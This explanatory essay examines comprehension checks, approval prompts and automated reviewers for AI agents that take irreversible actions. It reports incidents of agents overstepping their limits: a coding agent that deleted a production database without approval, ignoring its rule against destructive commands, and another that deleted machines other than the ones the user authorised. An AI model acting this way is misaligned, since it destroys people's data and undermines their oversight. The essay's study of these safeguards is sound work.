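# Checking that users understood before an AI agent takes irreversible actions

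## What it means to check that someone understood

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It can delete files, send email, make payments and run commands on a computer, often taking dozens of steps in a row for a task that someone described in a sentence. Some of those steps are irreversible. The usual safeguard is a confirmation prompt, where the agent stops, shows the person what it proposes to do, and waits for a yes or a no.

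When someone answers yes to a confirmation prompt, the log records their approval, but a reader can learn very little from it about what they expected to happen. People do approve dangerous commands. A comprehension check is any step that tests what the person believes the action will do, as distinct from whether they agree to it.

### Where the prompt sits

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the results so far, picks a tool, and fills in the details (which file, which recipient, how much money). The software around the model runs the tool and passes the result back, and the model picks again. An approval prompt, or confirmation dialog, interrupts the loop after the model picks a tool and before the software runs it.

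According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the company's office agent, Work, asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service. The person can press "Continue" to approve that one action, or "Always allow" to pre-authorise the function for the session. Someone who presses "Always allow" for one email therefore also approves later emails in that session, which may have different recipients and contents.

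Programmers may see hardly any approval prompts, so the ones they do see need to be good. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that stops before most file edits, shell commands and network access. But according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode unless someone changes the setting. In auto mode, an automated reviewer, which is a separate model, allows or blocks the agent's actions in the person's place. One option on the plan approval prompt also switches the session to auto mode, so a single yes can cover every later step that the reviewer allows. Anthropic warns users not to treat auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

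OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 so that agents can pay by card. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company promises a security check for every purchase. Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that the person reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves with something like Face ID or a fingerprint. A fingerprint confirms who approved the purchase, but it doesn't show whether that person noticed that a hotel room was non-refundable.

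### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, or can be undone only with more trouble or expense than the person would accept. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists being "difficult to undo" as one reason an action may need extra review. The company's examples include sending an email, deleting a file, changing sharing settings and making a purchase. These actions differ in how hard they are to undo and why.

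Some actions are irreversible in principle. Once a colleague has read a message, deleting it does not make them forget it. A leaked password stays leaked, although its owner can change it. Other actions are irreversible only in practice. A bank can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient can refuse, and a lawsuit to recover the money may last years.

Other actions become irreversible after a deadline. Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, a cloud hosting company, used to give customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume from its dashboard. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately and could not be undone. Someone who had only used the dashboard would have had good reason to think they could get the volume back. Even a 48-hour window helps only if somebody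 looks in time, which is far from certain when an agent works through a weekend.

The same command may be reversible or irreversible, depending on how it is carried out, what backups exist and how soon anyone notices. Both the person approving it and the agent may be wrong about any of these.

### Three ways an approval step fails

A comprehension check addresses only one kind of failure, in which a person approves an action without understanding it. The agent may also act without asking, or do something other than what the person understood and approved. Those failures need different remedies.

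In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the volume that held PocketOS's production database without asking anyone. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses, and the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, as Farrant reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call the API's delete function directly. The token had the broadest permissions issued by Railway, which hosted the database.

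The outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS had kept its latest backups in the same volume, which Crane had not realised, and the newest copy that seemed recoverable was three months old, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Crane described the loss as permanent for a weekend, then confirmed two days after the deletion that the data was back. The backups had only looked unavailable in Railway's interface.

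The agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands without explicit approval. When Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote "you never asked me to delete anything". That message is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model generates such text afterwards and on request. It does suggest that the agent had a written rule and made the call anyway. A comprehension check could not have helped, because there was no confirmation prompt to attach it to. A token with narrower permissions or a delay outside the model's control would have helped. Railway now also delays deletions through the API by 48 hours.

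Developers measure whether agents ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for confirmations during computer use, when a model operates a computer for someone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that July release, scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. These scores are high, but they don't measure anything about the person who answers.

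The best illustration of approval without understanding is a bank payment that involved no AI, described in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a US appeals court. Citibank handled the payments on a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, the bank meant to send the lenders some interest. The easiest way to do this in its loan software, Flexcube, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the loan as if Revlon were paying it off in full and direct the principal of about $894 million to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.

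Citibank required three people to review such a transaction. One entered the payment, another verified it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that entering the wash account in one field would hold the principal back. But Flexcube sent the principal out unless two other fields were also set, so the lenders received the full amount three years before it was due.

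Citibank found the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Traders thought Revlon was deeply insolvent, and the loan was selling at 20% to 30% of its face value, but the lenders had just received full payment. Some of them refused to return roughly $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. The Second Circuit vacated that ruling in September 2022, and in December Citibank settled with all ten lenders in the dispute, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The payment was legally reversible, but Citibank needed 28 months to reach those settlements.

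Flexcube ran what the three people had entered and approved, so the error lay in what they believed the form would do rather than in the software, even though nobody wanted the result. A fourth approver with the same belief would presumably have approved it too, so adding approvers does little to prevent a mistake that all of them share.

Suppose someone had asked the senior manager how much money was about to leave the bank. The manager would have said just the interest, a small fraction of what Flexcube was about to send. That question is a comprehension check, and it would have exposed the error before the payment went out, provided the person asking had got the true figure from the system that would carry out the payment. A colleague who also trusted the wash account would have accepted the manager's answer. Likewise, if an AI agent is wrong about the consequences of an action, its check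 only compares the user's mistaken belief with its own.

In the remaining kind of failure, the person understands the planned action but the agent does something else. OpenAI describes a case from its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent. A user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a shared server), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find those names where it looked, and it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. Later it reported that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped once the user objected.

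The published account is a summary of a few sentences by OpenAI's automated monitor, and it omits details such as what the user saw on screen and when. OpenAI says behaviour this serious is rare, though more common than with the previous model, GPT-5.5. A single case is enough to show the problem here, because the user could have answered any question about machines 1, 2 and 3 correctly and still lost machines 5, 6 and 7.

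Here too, the agent skipped a question it should have asked, this time about the substitutes. Unlike in the PocketOS case, the user had approved a deletion, and someone skimming the log might think that approval covered the deletion that took place. The remedy is to tie each approval to exact targets, so that the approval lapses if the targets change. The software that runs the agent's commands has to enforce this, because questioning the user can't.

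### Attention, understanding and agreement

Take an invented case. A bookkeeper asks an agent to free up storage, and the agent proposes deleting a shared folder. The bookkeeper would want to know the following before saying yes:

- The deletion removes 3,100 files, including last year's tax records.
- Four colleagues lose the same files.
- No backup exists.

Each of these is a key fact, meaning a consequence that could change this person's decision if they knew it. The agent could instead archive the folder, which would be reversible.

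The bookkeeper who clicks "Approve" may have paid attention to the prompt and agreed to the deletion without understanding it. Understanding means that what they expect to happen matches what will happen, at least on the key facts. The bookkeeper could read every word of the prompt, want the folder gone, and still suppose that the deletion removes only their own copy.

Many safeguards only test attention. One that Crane complained of not having at PocketOS was a step where the user must "type DELETE to confirm". Typing a word slows people down and may catch a stray click, but a bookkeeper who believes there is a backup will type it without hesitating, because typing it doesn't conflict with that belief. Crane also complained of not having a warning that the volume held production data. Such a warning at least shows the user a relevant fact, but someone still has to check whether the user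 took it in.

A user can also be right about some facts and wrong about others. The bookkeeper may know exactly how many files would be lost but wrongly expect to restore them from a backup. Knowing the number then does no good, because losing 3,100 files hardly matters to someone who expects to get them back. That is a reason to test each fact separately. People who are wrong about only one thing will tend to say yes to a general "Do you understand?" because they have no way of knowing that they are wrong.

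Understanding also doesn't require agreement. A bookkeeper who learns all the facts has understood, whether they then refuse or still want the folder deleted. If they still want it deleted, the comprehension check gives the agent no grounds for refusing, although the four colleagues haven't been asked and might object.

Clinicians check what a patient has understood with a method called teach-back. They ask the patient to say in their own words what will happen, correct any mistakes, and ask again. If the agent asked the bookkeeper to do the same, the bookkeeper might reply that the deletion clears out some of their own old files and that IT can restore anything important. The agent would then know that, before deleting anything, it had to explain that the deletion also affects colleagues and that there is no backup.

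## What a click on "Approve" shows and does not show

Most approval prompts collect only a click, without a question like the one to the bookkeeper. Researchers have still learned a good deal from clicks, mostly by showing people something they should refuse and counting how many refuse.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with a coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

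Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. In everyday work, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. The comparison is loose because the people and the work differ, but late in a session, testers seem to have refused dangerous commands hardly more often than users refuse commands in general.

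The experiment probably underestimates how well people catch dangerous commands at work, because the testers had no code or data of their own at stake. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, reviewed laboratory studies of browser warnings and found signs of this problem. In one study, 53% of all participants clicked through a security warning while logging in to a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Even if people protecting their own systems caught dangerous commands three times as often as Anthropic's testers, they would still approve most of those commands.

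Anthropic published the experiment in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so poor results for human reviewers would help justify its product. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. It also doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, which would show how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. Testers who click faster reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% may come from which testers got that far.

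Some of the testers who approved presumably never read the command. Others may have understood it and decided that damage to a test environment was acceptable. A comprehension check is for people who read the command but didn't understand what it would do, and there is no way to count them from the clicks alone.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue". A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because someone who studies every command will still approve 97% of them if 97% are harmless.

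Claude Code can write a plan for a whole task and submit it for approval before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands. The users are roughly the same people in both cases, so they evidently can give a proposal some thought.

However, people may reject plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. A plan involves choices that people often have preferences about, such as which software library to use or how much of the code to change, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for changes. Few people have opinions about a command that lists the files in a folder. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent works, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction,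 54% cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic's figures would therefore be much the same if people read plans closely for quality but missed every dangerous step. Planting such a step in a plan, as the vendor did with single commands, would show whether people catch it. For now, the 39% is decent evidence only that people read plans.

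### Habituation

The testers' decline over a session is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to something as it recurs, without deciding to pay less attention. On the usual account, the brain compares each new sight with a model of what it has seen before. When the two match, the brain responds less and relies on the model.

Habituation to warnings starts early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

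In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people each day for five days. The participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention recovered only partly overnight. Because the participants were rating pictures in a scanner, with nothing to approve or refuse, the team also ran an experiment outside the laboratory.

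In that experiment, 102 students used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday they picked three apps to try from an app store that the researchers had built but claimed to have no connection with. Before each download, the students saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. All the students had passed a quiz on which four permissions to refuse, and they knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

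At the start, the students refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. By the end, those who always saw the list in the same format refused 55%, though they saw fewer than five lists a day on average. The students still knew which permissions were risky. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, against 2.0 for the harmless ones.

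A person can know which actions are dangerous and still approve one because they have stopped looking at what they approve. Testing users once, when they first install an agent, is therefore a weak reason to trust their later approvals. A comprehension check probably has to come close to the decision, and it has to be about the specific action.

Habituation to one kind of dialog can also spread to others that resemble it. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They think that years of having to accept licence agreements in order to continue had trained people to do so. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the user's free choice lowered consent. A coding agent that uses the same box for reading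 a file and for deleting a database risks the same effect, since the person may have clicked through that box many times before the deletion comes up.

People do heed some warnings. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt measured how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million real browser warnings. Users continued to the site after 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 70% of Chrome's warnings about certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. Malware warnings were nearly always right, while certificate warnings were often false alarms.

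People clicked through Chrome's most common certificate warning 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common, and people clicked through them 57% of the time and took longer to do so. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue. It is only a correlation, and people may be more surprised by an expired certificate on a site that used to work. Still, the figures are some evidence that people will heed a warning if it is rare and usually right.

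### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default; they could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

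About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. These answers are hard to reconcile with testers' approval of 86% of clearly dangerous commands. People tend to overrate their own care, but they may also be more careful with their own systems than with a vendor's. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

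What practitioners check matters as much as how carefully they check it. A third of them check which file the request names, and a quarter concentrate on the command or title. They also consider whether the request fits the task. These shortcuts are sensible, but the bookkeeper's deletion would pass them all, because it names the right folder and deleting a folder fits the task of freeing up storage. The practitioners wouldn't learn from these checks that four colleagues would lose their files too. One interviewee recalled approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they expected. Yet 73% of survey respondents believed that they fully understood what their agents do.

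Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful with approval prompts than other developers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Bad code stays in the project, where someone may find it later, but a deletion or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

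Knowing about accidents doesn't seem to help much either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by heavy users hearing more stories and seeing more prompts. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers are self-reported. Hearing about accidents probably doesn't make people careless, but these results give little support to the idea that a general warning about risk makes people read prompts.

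Developers who make a habit of inspecting diffs, which are line-by-line listings of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve a command.

### Changing the look, adding a wait, making people type

If people stop looking at a prompt because it never changes, varying its appearance might help. Vance and colleagues gave about half of their students permission lists with changing colours, symbols and animations. By the end of the three weeks, those students still refused 76% of the forbidden apps, compared with 55% for the students with the fixed format.

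Both groups had the same apps and suffered no harm from the ones they accepted, so the difference can't come from students learning that the danger was fake. But the analysis covers only the risky apps and doesn't show whether the changing lists also made people refuse harmless ones. These students already knew which permissions to refuse, so they only needed to notice them. A new colour wouldn't help the bookkeeper, who has the wrong idea about the backup.

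Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several ways of directing people to the one line of a dialog that matters. In their first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games reached a site that seemed to need a plug-in. An installation dialog made to look like one from Windows then appeared. It listed the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone to pick the publisher's name from a list.

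A later experiment tested the same designs after heavy repetition. Participants answered one dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. The highlighted line contained nothing useful until it changed, without warning, to an instruction to answer no. The last column of the table comes from this experiment and the others from the first.

| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and couldn't name it later | Installed from Microsoft | Noticed the changed line at once |
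|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 61% | 51% | 63% | 14% |
| Yellow-on-black text | 39% | 32% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a wait | 31% | 15% | 60% | 59% |
| Swiping the cursor over the line | 36% | 26% | 56% | 58% |
| Typing out the name or line | 32% | 8% | 60% | 73% |

The coloured text worked well on people who had never seen it before but made no real difference once they had seen it repeatedly. A red "cannot be undone" label on every prompt would probably lose its effect too. The designs that kept working after repetition all made people wait or do something before they could approve.

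#### Waiting

In the first experiment, a five-second wait combined with a moving highlight halved installations from the fake publisher and hardly affected those from Microsoft. The results were less encouraging when the researchers tested waits on a different decision, with 573 new participants. The decision was whether to give a game permission, either to store a cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer.

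With a ten-second wait, approvals fell from 51% to 19% for the dangerous request and from 57% to 24% for the harmless one. The wait seems to have made people less willing to approve anything. About half of those who saw the dangerous request with the wait couldn't identify afterwards which permission the game had wanted, compared with 63% for the plain dialog. Fewer than 40 people saw each request with the wait, so these figures are imprecise. On this evidence, a forced delay can increase attention and refusals but does little for understanding.

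Extra clicks are even less useful for checking that users understood. Firefox users in 2013 had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, and Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of those who made the second click also made the third. They suspect that people decide once and then make whatever clicks remain.

#### Typing

Some services make people type the name of a database or project before deleting it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a similar design, and after repetition it was the best of their designs at getting people to notice a change. Typing the name should also help people catch a wrong target, since someone who believes they are deleting "test" will probably stop when they have to type "production". Typing a fixed word such as DELETE doesn't reveal this mistake, because the word is the same for every target.

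But people can notice a name without knowing what it implies. Of the 31 people in the first experiment who typed out "Miicr0s0ft" and then installed the software, 23 could pick out the false name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the false name and still installed the software often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They had a false belief about the consequences, much like the bookkeeper who believed there was a backup.

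To address that belief, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried one sentence explaining that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise. Installations from the fake publisher fell from 61% to 43%, while those from Microsoft stayed at 64%. That looks promising, but most people still didn't notice the false name, and the sentence may have worked only because it sounded alarming. The researchers counted it among their weaker designs and didn't test it again.

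Requiring people to type also makes them approve fewer harmless requests. For the game's permission request, typing cut approvals from 51% to 7% when the request was dangerous, but also from 57% to 23% when it was harmless. People who find prompts tedious can also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Requiring typing for every command would presumably lead more people to do the same.

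It makes more sense to reserve such steps for a few actions. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, followed up on the repetition experiment. When the dialog came up more often, the share of people who noticed the change at once fell to a third, according to the summary by Vance and colleagues.

### A warning that people obeyed without understanding

A redesign of Chrome's certificate warning is the clearest evidence that people can make safer choices without understanding the risk better. Chrome shows this warning when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted people to understand the warning, or at least to leave the site if they didn't.

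They said that a user who understood the warning would know that the attacker is somewhere on the network and that the website itself isn't the threat. The user would also know that only their data on that site are at risk, and that a warning on a well-run site, such as a bank's, is less likely to be a false alarm.

The team followed the published advice on warnings by making the text short, plain and free of technical terms. The new text required fewer than seven years of schooling to read, down from about eleven. Its heading was "Your connection is not private", and one sentence explained that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The team also made the button for leaving the site bright blue and hid the link for going ahead behind the word "Advanced".

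To test the wording, researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys, each with a picture of a warning in a neutral layout. One question was what might happen if you ignored the error while checking your email. The two choices were that your computer might get malware or, correctly, that a hacker might read your email. With the new text, 49% answered correctly, up from 38% with the old text but no better than guessing between the two choices.

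The new wording made no difference to people's understanding of which data were at risk. When asked about Bank of America's website, 18% correctly chose bank statements with either text. Most people chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. With either text, people as a group judged an attack on a bank connection more likely than one on a film site.

The researchers then tested the warnings on users of pre-release versions of Chrome for a month in 2014, with more than 4,000 warnings for each design. With the old text and old layout, people made the safe choice 30.9% of the time. The new text in the old layout raised this to 32.1%, and the new text in the new layout raised it to 58.3%. The wording therefore accounts for about one point of the 27-point improvement, and the layout for the rest. When Google released the new warning to everyone, safe choices rose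 from 37% to 62%. The figure was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the increase.

The surveys and the field experiment involved different people, so nobody knows whether those who left understood more than those who went ahead. Some may have left only because they couldn't find the link, as Felt and colleagues note. Still, the surveys give almost no sign that users had grasped the danger, which is what the jump from 31% to 58% would suggest on its own. Three years later, *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) still described low comprehension as an open problem, even though better designs had made people more cautious.

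Layout can just as easily push people towards saying yes. Machuletz and Böhme (2019) studied cookie consent dialogs in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*. People who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than people who didn't. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted it more often.

Google could push everyone in the same direction because leaving a suspect website is usually the safe choice. The developer of an AI agent often has no such choice to push people towards. Deleting the bookkeeper's folder may be the right thing to do, depending on what the bookkeeper wants once they know the facts. Hiding the "Approve" button would prevent some mistaken deletions, but it would also prevent some that people had good reason to want, and it wouldn't correct the bookkeeper's mistaken belief about the backup.

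## Choosing which actions need a check of understanding

A comprehension check takes longer than a click, and people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them. Developers should therefore use only a few checks and look first for safeguards that demand less of the user. If the agent can make an action reversible, a mistaken approval does much less harm. If it can't, an automated reviewer may be able to decide whether the action should go ahead. The remaining actions depend on what the particular user wants, and a check makes sense for these only if the possible loss is large enough to justify the interruption.

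### Making the action reversible

The bookkeeper's agent could move the shared folder to cheap archive storage instead of deleting it, or hide it now and delete it in 30 days. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it. Many commands have a trial mode that only lists the files they would delete.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that must change course partway through a task, argues that once an agent has taken a step that can't be exactly undone, putting it right always involves some effort or loss. Only changes to the tools can reduce this. Developers can make actions reversible by default, add functions that compensate for them, or schedule irreversible steps late in the task.

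People may expect an undo button to do more than it can. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a complete copy of that state exists, the user can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

In another test, a colleague edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work every time. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. These were small, scripted tests, but the same problem can arise in any shared folder.

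*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends explaining what an undo would do, as well as giving the command. For the bookkeeper, "you can bring the folder back until 30 June, without any later changes" would be more useful than "undo available". The system in *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so the person can inspect them before approving.

Little research on agents deals with undoing actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Some effects of an action can remain even after it is cancelled. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that shares its user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, leaving the address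 with the first restaurant.

### Grading the actions that remain

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is an early public example of grading. Operator, released as a research preview in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Operator was supposed to ask before it made a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event. On some sensitive sites, such as email, it paused whenever the user looked away, and it refused to trade stocks.

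Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical tasks and found 13 harmful errors. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The reminder is a good reason to grade severity and reversibility separately, because correcting the date takes seconds, but a user who doesn't notice the error may miss a dose.

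OpenAI said that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The 90% figure presumably depends on users catching nearly every mistake they are shown, which is hard to believe given the experiments with approval prompts.

Waghmare and Sufi propose a finer scale, with a default policy for each class:

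| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The user can put back a saved state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
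| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Developers can give each tool a class as a first guess, but the same tool can belong in several. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. They also drafted class labels for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these labels with an AI's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the rest moved to a higher class.

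An action's risk also depends on earlier steps. For example, sending an email is riskier after the agent has read confidential files. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software can treat any action that might send data out as irreversible, unless the user has approved the destination. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counted 1,904 requests for approval, nine more than under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In 29 recorded attacks, the software would have asked for approval before the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times under the simpler rule. The improvement came entirely from counting visits to web pages as possible leaks.

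*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and buying things, always need approval. The rule is easy to apply, but it requires the same approval for a short email confirming a meeting time as for a press release. Someone whose agent handles their email would see the same prompt dozens of times a day. The guide also suggests considering how many people an action affects, how sure the agent is of what the user meant, what the action costs and whether it is new.

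In current products, a model often makes the decision that Operator would have left to the user. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic says it designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an external destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's computer-use tool have to apply their own permission rules.

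### What an automated reviewer can settle

An automated reviewer is most useful when it can look up the facts it needs. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer only had to compare the request with the action to stop it. Before a command that might discard unsaved code, the reviewer also receives the state of the project, so it can tell what the user would lose.

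In the same way, a reviewer could find out that the bookkeeper's folder has no backup. But it can't look up whether the bookkeeper still wants last year's tax records. It could guess that most people would want to keep them, and block the deletion, but some people keep the originals elsewhere and want to free up the space.

Anthropic has evidence from real use that automated review prevents accidents. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Something like deleting rows from a production database scored 7 for severity. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

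Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode's percentage would also fall if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even though no one would be safer. Anthropic makes both the product and the model that it reviews. Still, the result agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, who refused far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer blocked. Auto mode probably prevents more serious accidents than prompts do as most people use them.

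One objection is that no single reviewer can suit everyone. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), language models judged 125 agent actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Role-playing models are a poor substitute for people, but real users surely differ in how much risk they accept.

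*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that the more a system handles by itself, the less practice the people who remain responsible get at judging its work, so they are least prepared when it fails. The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise.

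Their argument is plausible, though much of the evidence they cite concerns other uses of automation and AI. It is also a weak reason to ask people about everything, because approving hundreds of harmless commands gives them little practice in judgement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which seems more likely to help.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the testers' experiment. After Anthropic strengthened it, the reviewer still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks in a test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Those miss rates may be acceptable for a test folder but not for a company's only database.

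A sensible division is for the reviewer to block actions that are plainly wrong and for the agent to ask the user about choices that depend on the user's wishes. Claude Code already returns to manual approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Those are promising times to check the user's understanding, because something unusual is happening.

### When a check is worth its cost

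A check pays for itself on average when:

(share of proposals an informed person would refuse) × (chance the check reveals it) × (loss avoided) > (cost of the check)

Suppose an informed person would refuse 0.5% of a certain kind of proposal, a check reveals the problem 60% of the time, and each mistake costs $5,000. The check is worth 0.005 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $15. If it takes 40 seconds and the person's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs about $0.67. If a mistake costs only $20, the same check is worth $0.06, less than a tenth of its cost. The check breaks even when a mistake costs about $222.

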